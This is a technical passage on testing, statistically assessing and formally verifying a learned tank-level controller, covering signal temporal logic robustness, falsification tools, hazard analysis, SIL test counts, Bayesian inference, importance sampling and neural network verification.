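In ordinary code, tests at 84.9, 85.0 and 85.1 cm catch a programmer who wrote "more than 85" instead of "85 or more". If the program passes them, it will handle 87.3 cm correctly too, because the same line of code decides all these cases. A neural network has no such line, so its switching point depends on training and might be 84.2 cm. It could also give wrong answers around 87.3 cm that the boundary tests would miss, so a correct result for one member of a class is weak evidence about the others.

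The tank example avoids the problem because it has only 8,008 possible inputs. R3 determines the action for the 6,006 inputs with the timer below 3. For the rest, R2 determines the action for 151 readings, from 85.0 to 100.0 cm with the valve open, and the unwritten rule does so for 200 more with the valve closed. Testers can check all 6,357 of these inputs in a moment. The policy is free to choose its action on the remaining 1,651.

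Tests of a controller with a camera or twenty sensors have to sample its possible inputs. TR 5469 proposes four criteria for the samples. Every scenario in the hazard analysis needs test data, the data must include reasonable variations of each scenario, the data must be numerous and diverse enough, and the results must stay stable under small changes that a human would consider irrelevant. A policy that closed at 85.2 cm but not at 85.3 cm would fail the fourth criterion.

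### Why single inputs are not enough

No row of the table comes from R1 alone, because whether the tank overflows depends on what happens after the decision. Suppose the level can in fact rise by 3 cm per second. The policy reads 84.9 cm and leaves the valve open, which is allowed at that level. A second later it reads 87.9 cm and correctly requests closure, but the level reaches 90.9 cm by the time the valve has closed. The policy therefore violates R1 even though it passes all the single-input tests.

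Each action a feedback controller takes also changes the level it reads next, so a slight tendency to wait can lead, over many steps, to a state that no tester thought of. A test for a whole run therefore fixes a starting state, a pattern of demand over time and any injected faults, then lets the policy act. These tests use the inflow classes: a falling or steady level, a rise of up to 2.5 cm per second, and a faster rise that breaks the recorded assumption.

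A reading of 84.9 cm was harmless as a single input, but it is the worst case in a run at the maximum rate, because the level crosses 85 cm just after the reading. The next reading is 87.4 cm, and the valve closes at 89.9 cm, only 0.1 cm below the limit in R1.

Each test also needs a test oracle, a source of correct answers for judging the outcome. According to TR 5469, a reliable oracle is difficult to construct for reinforcement learning. It suggests, among other options, back-to-back testing against a well-tested alternative. The conventional tank program could serve as that alternative, but the two controllers may disagree without either being unsafe, for instance when the policy closes early at 84 cm. For safety alone, a better oracle is a program that checks each recorded run against the requirements. The requirements must first be written in a form that a program can evaluate.

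### R1 to R3 as formulas

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are G, "at every moment in the interval", and F, "at some moment in the interval". For a run of T seconds, the tank requirements become:

```
R1:  G[0,T] (level ≤ 90)
R2:  G[0,T] (level ≥ 85  →  F[0,2] closed)
R3:  G[0,T] (switch  →  G(0,3) no switch)
```

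The arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold". The round brackets in R3 exclude the end points, so a switch does not conflict with itself and another switch may follow after exactly 3 seconds.

A program can evaluate such a formula as true or false, or it can calculate the robustness value, written ρ, which is the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules:

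- a comparison scores its distance from the limit, so "level ≤ 90" scores 90 − level;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger;
- G takes the lowest score in its interval, and F takes the highest.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that the run violates it. For R1 this gives ρ = min over t of (90 − level(t)). A run with readings of 82, 86, 88 and 87 cm has margins of 8, 4, 2 and 3 cm, so it scores 2. A run that peaks at 91 cm scores −1, and one that peaks at exactly 90 cm scores 0. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) counts a score of 0 as satisfaction, which fits the wording of R1.

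R2 has the form "if A then B", which is the same as "not A, or B", so its score at each moment is the larger of the distance below 85 cm and the highest valve score in the next 2 seconds. The valve position is not a distance, so someone has to assign it numbers, say +1 for closed and −1 for open. If the valve closes at the third reading of the example run and stays closed, the four moments score 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the run scores 1.

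A run that stays at 40 cm throughout scores at least 45 on R2, far more than the run that tested the closure. It meets the requirement only because the level never reached 85 cm, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Testers who report robustness for R2 therefore also need to report how many runs triggered it.

Mixed units also distort the score. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a cart must stay within 0.1 units of the centre of its track while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright. The formula joins the two conditions with "and", so its score is the smaller of the two margins and can never exceed 0.1. A drop in the pole's margin from 10 degrees to 2 therefore does not change the score.

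### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification uses the robustness value ρ to search for violations. A program proposes a test, runs the simulator, calculates ρ and uses it to choose the next test. It stops when ρ falls below zero or when it has used up its budget. The program is looking for the starting state x₀ and the input signal u that minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)), where φ is the formula and M is the simulator with the controller inside it.

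For the tank, the signal is the demand. The testers could describe a minute of demand with seven numbers, its value every 10 seconds, and add the starting level as an eighth. A run that peaks at 88 cm scores 2 on R1 and one that peaks at 89.5 cm scores 0.5, so the search moves towards demands like those in the second run. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for both runs.

The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next test. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them in an annual competition, with ten attempts at each requirement and generally up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. ARIsTEO fits an approximation of the system that takes less compute to run, and searches that first. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause violations. GLLMPro uses a large language model, GPT-5, to generate candidate tests.

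In one benchmark system, a neural network holds a magnet at a reference position. Whenever the magnet strays beyond a tolerance, it must return within 2 seconds and then stay inside for 1 second, a requirement with much the same form as R2. When the test inputs had a fixed format, even random testing found a violation in all ten attempts, after 277 simulations on average, compared with 76 for the Bayesian optimiser in a tool called Ψ-TaLiRo. With a slightly wider tolerance, random testing found a violation in four of ten attempts and Ψ-TaLiRo in none, while GLLMPro found one in all ten, after 170 simulations on average.

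The number of simulations allowed matters as much as the choice of tool. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a falsifier around a smaller language model and allowed it 100 simulations. It pushed a simulated car over its speed limit in the first simulation of every attempt. Input names such as "throttle" and "brake" helped. On the magnet, with its original tolerance and freely shaped inputs, it succeeded once in ten attempts. It found no violations of two requirements about gears, because a gear is a whole number and the robustness value stays flat over wide regions. The valve in R2 and R3 would create the same difficulty.

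*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The tool uses the agent's training log to build a model of how the agent and its surroundings behave. It runs each candidate test in this model and sends only the 50 most promising to the real simulator. The study tested a parking agent, which failed in 1.4 percent of ordinary test configurations, a walking humanoid that must stay upright (6.6 percent) and a driving agent (12.8 percent). On parking, 50 random tests found 0.5 new failures on average, while the best guided search found 14.5. The best guided search found 21.5 on the humanoid and 12.2 on the driving agent.

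These figures measure the search and cannot serve as failure rates. The parking agent fails in 29 percent of the guided tests because the tool selects hard cases. How much failure-free operation a SIL requires is a separate statistical question.

Xu and colleagues also reran 4,547 parking configurations from the log with the finished agent. Of these, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures. Even a large number of results from training therefore cannot serve as evidence for the frozen policy.

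A search that finds many failures can still leave parts of the input space untested. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares several test generators and finds that two of them concentrate on small regions of the input space. One of the two, G-Model, missed failures in Mountain Car, and running more tests helped little. A safety case needs a generator that spreads its tests, even if it finds fewer failures, because a developer who repairs one well-explored fault may not know about another elsewhere.

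### Tests derived from the hazard analysis

Falsification can only test requirements that someone has written. Hazard analysis can supply other tests by starting with the harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control and identifies the contexts in which a control action would be unsafe. A controller may omit a needed action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time, or apply an action for too long or too short a time. For the tank, engineers can build tests around a policy that never closes the inlet, one that opens it at 84 cm just before demand drops, one that closes it a second too late, and one that reopens it too soon.

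STPA normally examines the parts of the control system, but a trained network has no parts to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace that step with experiments. They divide the mission into phases, list the unsafe actions for each phase and then systematically disturb the controller to see which of those actions occur. The disturbances include a sensor delay of up to 5 frames, an actuator lag of up to 5 time steps and wind of up to 40 miles per hour.

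They applied the method to a simulated delivery drone that has to fly through a forest and stay at least 0.25 m from every obstacle. After 20 million training steps, they tested how well it flew around a single tree, over 20 episodes.

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Success fell to 90 percent in tests with no wind and a cluster of three trees. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to one unsafe action on their list, an avoidance manoeuvre of the wrong strength.

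But "success" here means getting past the obstacle. Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer than 0.25 m, which violates the first safety constraint in the analysis. A monitor for G(distance ≥ 0.25) would have returned a negative robustness value for flights listed as successes in the table. The data do not support the paper's conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s, because the drone violated the separation constraint and one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed.

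An earlier account of the drone tests differs on this point. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from September 2025 by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), gives the same rates of 100, 90 and 55 percent. However, it marks the separation as maintained in the first case and describes the wind in the third as heavy, while the 2026 paper lists 55 percent under medium wind. According to the slides, training with wind raised the 55 percent rate to 95 percent. An assessor would have to resolve such discrepancies before using either document, and would want the separation itself reported for every run.

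The method still mapped the conditions in which performance collapses, which testing R1 to R3 alone would not do. For the tank, the equivalent would be a series of runs with increasing sensor delay or an increasingly slow valve, which would show how much margin the policy has beyond the stated assumptions.

### What passed tests leave open

Tests derived by any of these techniques miss whatever the specification omits. A policy that never opens the inlet passes every test of R1 to R3, and only a throughput test exposes the fault. Other omissions are harder to notice. If the hazard team overlooked a cleaning line that also feeds the tank, no test class includes it, and closing the inlet will not stop the level from rising. Conventional software has the same weakness, but a reviewer can at least read the code to see everything the program does. A trained policy may behave in ways that no requirement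 mentions, and black-box tests derived from the requirements do not check for them.

There are also far too many possible runs to test them all. If demand can take just five values and changes once per second, a single minute allows 5⁶⁰ demand patterns, roughly 10⁴². Listing all 8,008 inputs shows what the policy does in each state, but the tank's behaviour over time also depends on the demand pattern.

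TR 5469 says developers should show that a simulator suits its purpose, can reveal the faults in question, is correctly programmed and matches the real system. If the real valve takes 1.5 seconds to close but the simulated one takes 1 second, the run that peaked at 89.9 cm in simulation will peak at just over 91 cm in the plant. If the policy was also trained in that simulator, training and testing share the same error, and more simulated runs will not reveal it. Physical tests can, but cost and time limit developers to far fewer of them.

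Finally, a search may miss violations that a different search would find. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 units during the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a violation. One of them, Part-X, gave an upper limit of zero, at 95 percent confidence, for the share of freely shaped inputs that break the requirement. Yet Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list a result from the 2025 competition in which another tool, FReaK, found violations of the same requirement in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026. Participants can choose how to shape the inputs, so the searches in the two years may not have covered the same ones.

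## How many failure-free tests does a safety integrity level require?

To show with 95 percent confidence that a function that acts on demand meets its safety integrity level, testers need 29 failure-free tests at SIL 1 and 29,956 at SIL 4. For a controller that acts continuously, they need 300,000 failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4. They have to draw the tests at random from the conditions of real operation, so searches for failing runs do not count.

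### The target figures

IEC 61508 sets safety integrity targets on two scales. For a low-demand function, which has to act at most once a year, the target is a probability of failure on demand. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists the low-demand bands, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both scales.

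| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales agree for a function that acts once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure probability of 0.001 per demand comes to about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

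The scale that applies depends on the tank policy's role. If the policy alone controls the inlet, it acts every second, so the hourly scale applies. If a conventional controller runs the tank and a learned protection function closes the inlet about once a year, the low-demand scale applies.

SIL 1, the lowest grade, is not very strict. Taken at face value, the failure rates of the parking agent and the humanoid that Xu and colleagues tested would fall in its low-demand band. The driving agent's failure rate of 12.8 percent would be too high for SIL 1, and none of the three would reach SIL 2.

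### The dispute over software failure rates

The standard sets these figures for random hardware failure. According to ABB, a SIL also depends on the hardware architecture and the systematic capability. Software falls under systematic capability, so a developer does not have to show a failure rate for the program.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd. The safety function cannot meet its numerical target if the software fails too often, so the software must have a target too. They think developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets its target, but know of very few who have.

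Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it at SIL 4 for validating the software. Annex D of Part 7 has a table of required test counts, but it addresses existing software with a record of use, such as operating systems. Ladkin (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, says the annex needs revising. The aviation software standard DO-178C rejects software failure rates, on the grounds that the available methods do not give trustworthy results.

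Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. Their main objection is that the probability of failure changes from one execution to the next. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the program's environment. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program is either correct or incorrect, but point out that it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs, so its errors also occur unpredictably. A tank policy that fails only when demand drops sharply at 84.9 cm will fail as often as that happens.

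The frozen tank policy is one of the easier cases for this reply because it has no calendar or hidden counter, and its three inputs fully determine its output. Even Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant failure probability might be a fair assumption for a simple interlock without memory. A recurrent network would be open to their objection because it carries information from one step to the next.

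### From a target to a number of tests

Suppose a controller fails on each demand with probability p, independently of all other demands. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that a controller exactly at the limit would pass all n tests at most 5 percent of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p
```

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At p = 0.001 the exact formula gives 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 demands. For a continuous function with λ failures per hour, the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), which gives t ≥ 3/λ.

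| SIL | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Failure-free hours, 95% | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 44 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 299 | 459 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 300 million | 34,000 |

These counts use the upper limit of each band, as Ladkin and Littlewood do. Annex D uses the lower limit and so requires ten times as much, for example 300 million hours for continuous SIL 3. The stricter count has some justification, because the band covers the whole safety function, from level sensor to valve, and software that only just meets the upper limit leaves no allowance for hardware failures.

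If one filling of the real tank takes five minutes, 2,995 fillings take a little over ten days, so a team could test a low-demand SIL 3 function on the plant itself, with water. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that assessors have successfully used statistical methods on the protection software of British nuclear power plants, which also acts on demand. But to test the tank policy as the sole controller at SIL 3, the team would need to run 1,000 identical tanks for 3.4 years.

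Counting each decision as a test does not help either. The policy makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ failures per decision. The formula then requires 108 billion decisions, which take the same 30 million hours.

### Do the assumptions hold for a learned controller?

The first assumption is about the operational profile, which is how often each situation occurs in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in testing must be identical to the future one, not just similar. They describe software whose developers were sure that it did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

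A feedback controller complicates the profile because its own actions determine which states it encounters. A policy that reopens the inlet at 79 cm lets the level reach 85 cm far more often than one that reopens it at 70 cm. The team therefore has to define the profile by outside conditions, such as customer demand and sensor faults, and let each policy generate its own levels.

Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator that starts every run from a fresh random state, but harder to claim for plant records. If inflow surges for a minute and the policy opens and closes the valve ten times, those ten demands share one cause and are closer to a single test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the result. Short runs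 also miss problems that develop slowly. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

The calculation is also valid only if the pass criterion catches every failure. A monitor for R1 alone would miss a late closure if customers happened to draw more liquid just in time, so the team has to check R2 separately. Runs in which the level never reaches 85 cm satisfy R2 vacuously and cannot count as demands. Senczyszyn and colleagues recorded drone flights as successes even though the drone had come too close to the tree, which would also have inflated the count.

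A simulator has to match the plant, because the bound applies to the system the team tested and the formula has no term for differences between the two. If the real valve is slower than the simulated one, the policy could pass 30 million simulated hours and still break R1 in the plant.

### Why retraining resets the count

The failure probability p applies to only one frozen policy. Retraining produces a different function with its own unknown p, even if only one reward weight changed. Daniels and Tudor apply the same rule to ordinary software, where the count of failure-free tests starts again after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. A programmer might argue that a change to the display code cannot affect the valve logic, but the developers of a retrained network have no such argument.

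Repeated retraining also weakens the claim of 95 percent confidence. Suppose every version fails on 1 percent of demands, the SIL 2 limit, and the team runs 299 new tests on each. Any one version has about a 5 percent chance of passing them all by luck. If the team retrains after each failed campaign, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the first 20 versions will pass. An assessor therefore needs the record of abandoned versions as well as the final result.

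Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much evidence can carry over between versions of a self-driving car, for example after a learned component is retrained. In their example, the first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the safety claim. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80 percent about 170 million.

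The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the calculation for the first version also used strong evidence gathered before road testing, while the one for the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse. Tank developers who want to reuse old tests would have to justify a figure like 99 percent. A higher average return would not justify it, because return also rewards throughput.

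### The classical limits

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who has no prior opinion of a system and has seen it run for t hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). The chance of surviving another t hours is therefore even, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

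Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion with classical statistics. An aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first and each later repair removes a rarer one. In the records of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the mean achieved by then. The models behind such figures usually assume that a repair leaves the rest of the program intact, which a team cannot assume when it repairs a policy by retraining it.

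Cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. If the tank simulator runs 10,000 times faster than the real tank, 100 processors can complete 30 million hours of testing in 30 hours. This largely removes the statistical obstacle at SIL 3 for such a simple system, but doubts about the simulator and the pass criterion remain. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the other evidence about it, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

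### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can include that other evidence by using Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results. However, nobody can justify a complete distribution, and with few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 percent confident that p is below 0.00001". The method then finds the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

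Let θ be the prior confidence that p is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and let L be the limit that the assessor wants to establish. With no failures, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above L. Solving for 95 percent posterior confidence gives approximately:

```
n ≈ ln(19 · (1 − θ) / θ) / (L − ε)
```

For a low-demand SIL 3 function with L = 0.001 and ε = 0.00001, an assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs 755 failure-free demands instead of 2,995. An assessor who starts with 10 percent needs 5,191.

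Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, whose core functions rely on machine learning. They wanted 95 percent confidence that the cars cause no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles. With 90 percent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. With 10 percent prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. By the time of the study, Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

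The saving depends on having a source for the 90 percent prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. The tank policy as sole controller has no such subsystem, so its developers would need another source, such as a proof about the network. Further testing cannot replace a missing prior. If the assessor's only prior is less than 100 percent confidence in the goal ε, no number of failure-free demands will support a claim better than ε.

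Salako and Muhammad show that an apparently neutral prior can contain assumptions that greatly reduce the number of tests required. They ask how many failure-free demands justify about 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. The answer is 4,602 if the assessor treats all values of p as equally likely, but 46,861 if the assessor keeps only three coarse statements from that prior and assumes the worst about everything else.

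They also consider what happens when a test fails and the developers fix the fault. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing can be more cautious than discarding the old results and starting again. The total number of demands required then rises from 4,602 to 9,229 under the equal-likelihood prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the conservative one. Under some other priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

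### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Plain random testing spends nearly all its runs on ordinary situations. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* notes that the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/P for a failure probability P. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing more tests from dangerous conditions and correcting for the bias afterwards. If a situation x has probability p(x) in operation and q(x) in the test plan, each failure in that situation counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

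```
estimated P = (1/N) · sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs
```

Suppose a violent surge of inflow occurs in one of every 100,000 operational runs of the tank. The testers put it in half of their 10,000 simulated runs, so each failure during a surge has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 50 of the 5,000 surge runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or one failure in 10 million runs. With plain sampling, the testers would need about 10 million runs to see a single failure.

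ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists importance sampling among the ways to choose simulated scenarios and recommends testing rare but serious events more often than they occur. Testers who do this have to apply importance weights to the results, because the simple 3/p rule no longer holds.

Testers rarely know in advance where the failures are. A common solution is to fit a fast approximation of the simulator and use it to choose the test distribution. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) develops this approach. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that the distribution must give every failing situation some chance of appearing. The cross-entropy work reports that estimates become less stable when the failures lie in several separate regions. This is a particular concern for neural networks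 because their errors need not cluster around the trip point.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) guards against such gaps by mixing tests near suspected failures with tests from the ordinary distribution. The mixture keeps the importance weights bounded, so one can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level.

In the tank example, that ordinary part comes from the 5,000 runs without a surge. None of them failed, so by the 3/p rule the failure probability in ordinary conditions is at most 0.0006 at 95 percent confidence. That bound is 6,000 times the estimate of one in 10 million, so the estimate holds only if the policy never fails outside a surge.

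## Can a safety requirement be proved of the trained network?

A safety requirement can be proved for a small controller. Current tools can often prove within seconds that a network the size of the tank policy gives the right output for every input in a region. They can also prove that some plants stay safe under such a network, although they can still fail on a plant with only four state variables. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the controller, and often of the plant, so an assessor has to accept the model along with the proof.

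### A claim about the network and a claim about the tank

A claim about the network alone has the form "for every input in region X, the output lies in set Y". R2 gives one such claim for the tank: for every level from 85 to 90 cm, with the valve open and the timer at 3, the network scores "close" higher than "open". The claim does not include inflow, valve speed or the passage of time.

A claim about the closed loop covers the controller and the plant together. It has the form "from every state in a starting set, the plant controlled by this network never reaches a bad state". For R1, the claim could be that the level never exceeds 90 cm if the valve is open, the level starts at 80 cm or lower and it rises by at most 2.5 cm per second. To prove this, engineers need a model of the plant, usually a set of differential equations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*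 (2025) also mentions hybrid automata, which combine equations with jumps between modes, such as the valve moving from open to closed.

The first claim does not imply the second, just as a policy can pass every single-input test and still violate R1.

Checking all 8,008 possible inputs already proves the first claim for the tank policy. Engineers need proof tools when readings vary continuously or come from many sensors. Falsification can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

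### Bound propagation and splitting

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose it decides when to close an open valve, once the timer is at 3, and reads only the level x:

```
h1 = max(0, x − 80)
h2 = max(0, x − 84)
d  = 2·h1 − h2 − 6        request "close" if d > 0
```

Here d is the score for "close" minus the score for "open". The max operation, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

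The calculation starts with the level interval, 85 to 90 cm, and finds an interval for each quantity in turn. h1 lies between 5 and 10, and h2 between 1 and 6. Combining the smallest h1 with the largest h2 gives a lower bound for d of 2 · 5 − 6 − 6 = −2. This bound does not prove the claim, but it does not refute it either, because h1 equals 5 only at 85 cm and h2 equals 6 only at 90 cm, so the two values never occur together.

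Splitting the interval in half tightens the bound.

| Levels (cm) | h1 | h2 | Lower bound for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 90 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 6 | −2 |
| 85 to 87.5 | 5 to 7.5 | 1 to 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 87.5 to 90 | 7.5 to 10 | 3.5 to 6 | 3 |

The bound is positive in both halves, so the network outputs a closure request at every level from 85 to 90 cm. Engineers call the layer-by-layer calculation "bound propagation" and the repeated splitting "branch and bound".

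The leading tools need fewer splits because they use formulas in x instead of intervals. Above 84 cm, both neurons pass on their input unchanged, so d = 2(x − 80) − (x − 84) − 6 = x − 82, which is at least 3 from 85 cm upwards. Below 84 cm, h2 stays at zero, so its graph bends at 84 cm. If a region contains this bend, the tool bounds h2 between two straight lines, and splits the region at the bend if the resulting bounds are too loose.

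Every neuron with a bend inside the region can double the number of cases, so the tank policy's 128 hidden units allow up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 10³⁸. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this growth limited early tools. The general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so probably no method is fast on every network. In practice, many neurons have no bend inside the region, and the number of cases stays manageable.

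### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its prototype uses 45 networks to choose turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters, five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs, one per advisory.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The solver takes the network and the negation of the desired property as one set of constraints. If no input satisfies them all, the property holds. The solver splits on a neuron only when necessary, to limit the number of cases.

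The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The fastest tools settled most of them in a few seconds or less. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

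Results on other networks vary widely.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

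The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. In the VGGNet16 problems, the verifier must determine whether small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel, can alter its classification. A proof about a controller usually has to cover a much larger region of inputs, such as every reading the plant can produce.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. That track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in the previous year's competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

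### Reachable sets for the closed loop

To prove R1, a tool has to follow the level over time. The two-neuron network, for example, requests closure at any reading above 83 cm. Suppose the valve takes up to 1 second to move and reopens only at 70 cm or below, as in the conventional program.

1. The valve is open, the timer is at 3 and the level is anywhere up to 80 cm. The network leaves the valve open, and a second later the level is at most 82.5 cm.
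2. These readings are still below 83 cm, so the valve stays open and the level reaches at most 85 cm.
3. Some readings are now above 83 cm. From these, the network requests closure and the level reaches at most 87.5 cm before the valve has closed. From the others, the valve stays open and the level reaches at most 85.5 cm.
4. Readings between 83 and 85.5 cm lead to closure at 88 cm or lower. Readings up to 83 cm lead to at most 85.5 cm, as in step 3, so further steps add no new states.

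Once the valve has closed, the level cannot rise. When the timer reaches 3 after the valve reopens, the level is at most 80 cm, and the system is back in the starting set. The level therefore never exceeds 88 cm, and R1 holds for as long as the tank runs.

Tools for larger systems repeat a similar cycle. They enclose the possible states in a geometric shape, propagate it through the network to bound the control action, and then enclose every state the plant can reach before the next action. They also check whether the shape touches the bad set. Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess carries into the next cycle. Splitting the starting set reduces the excess but takes more computation.

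The tank policy has no memory, which makes a safety requirement easier to prove. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) distinguishes such stateless controllers from recurrent networks, for which a tool must also enclose the possible internal states.

### What the closed-loop tools can handle

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 benchmarks. No controller has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no plant has more than 12 state variables. These are some of the results for controllers that act at fixed intervals:

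| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Three tools proved it, in 0.5 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor holding its height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes, JuliaReach did not |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 s and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, CORA did not |
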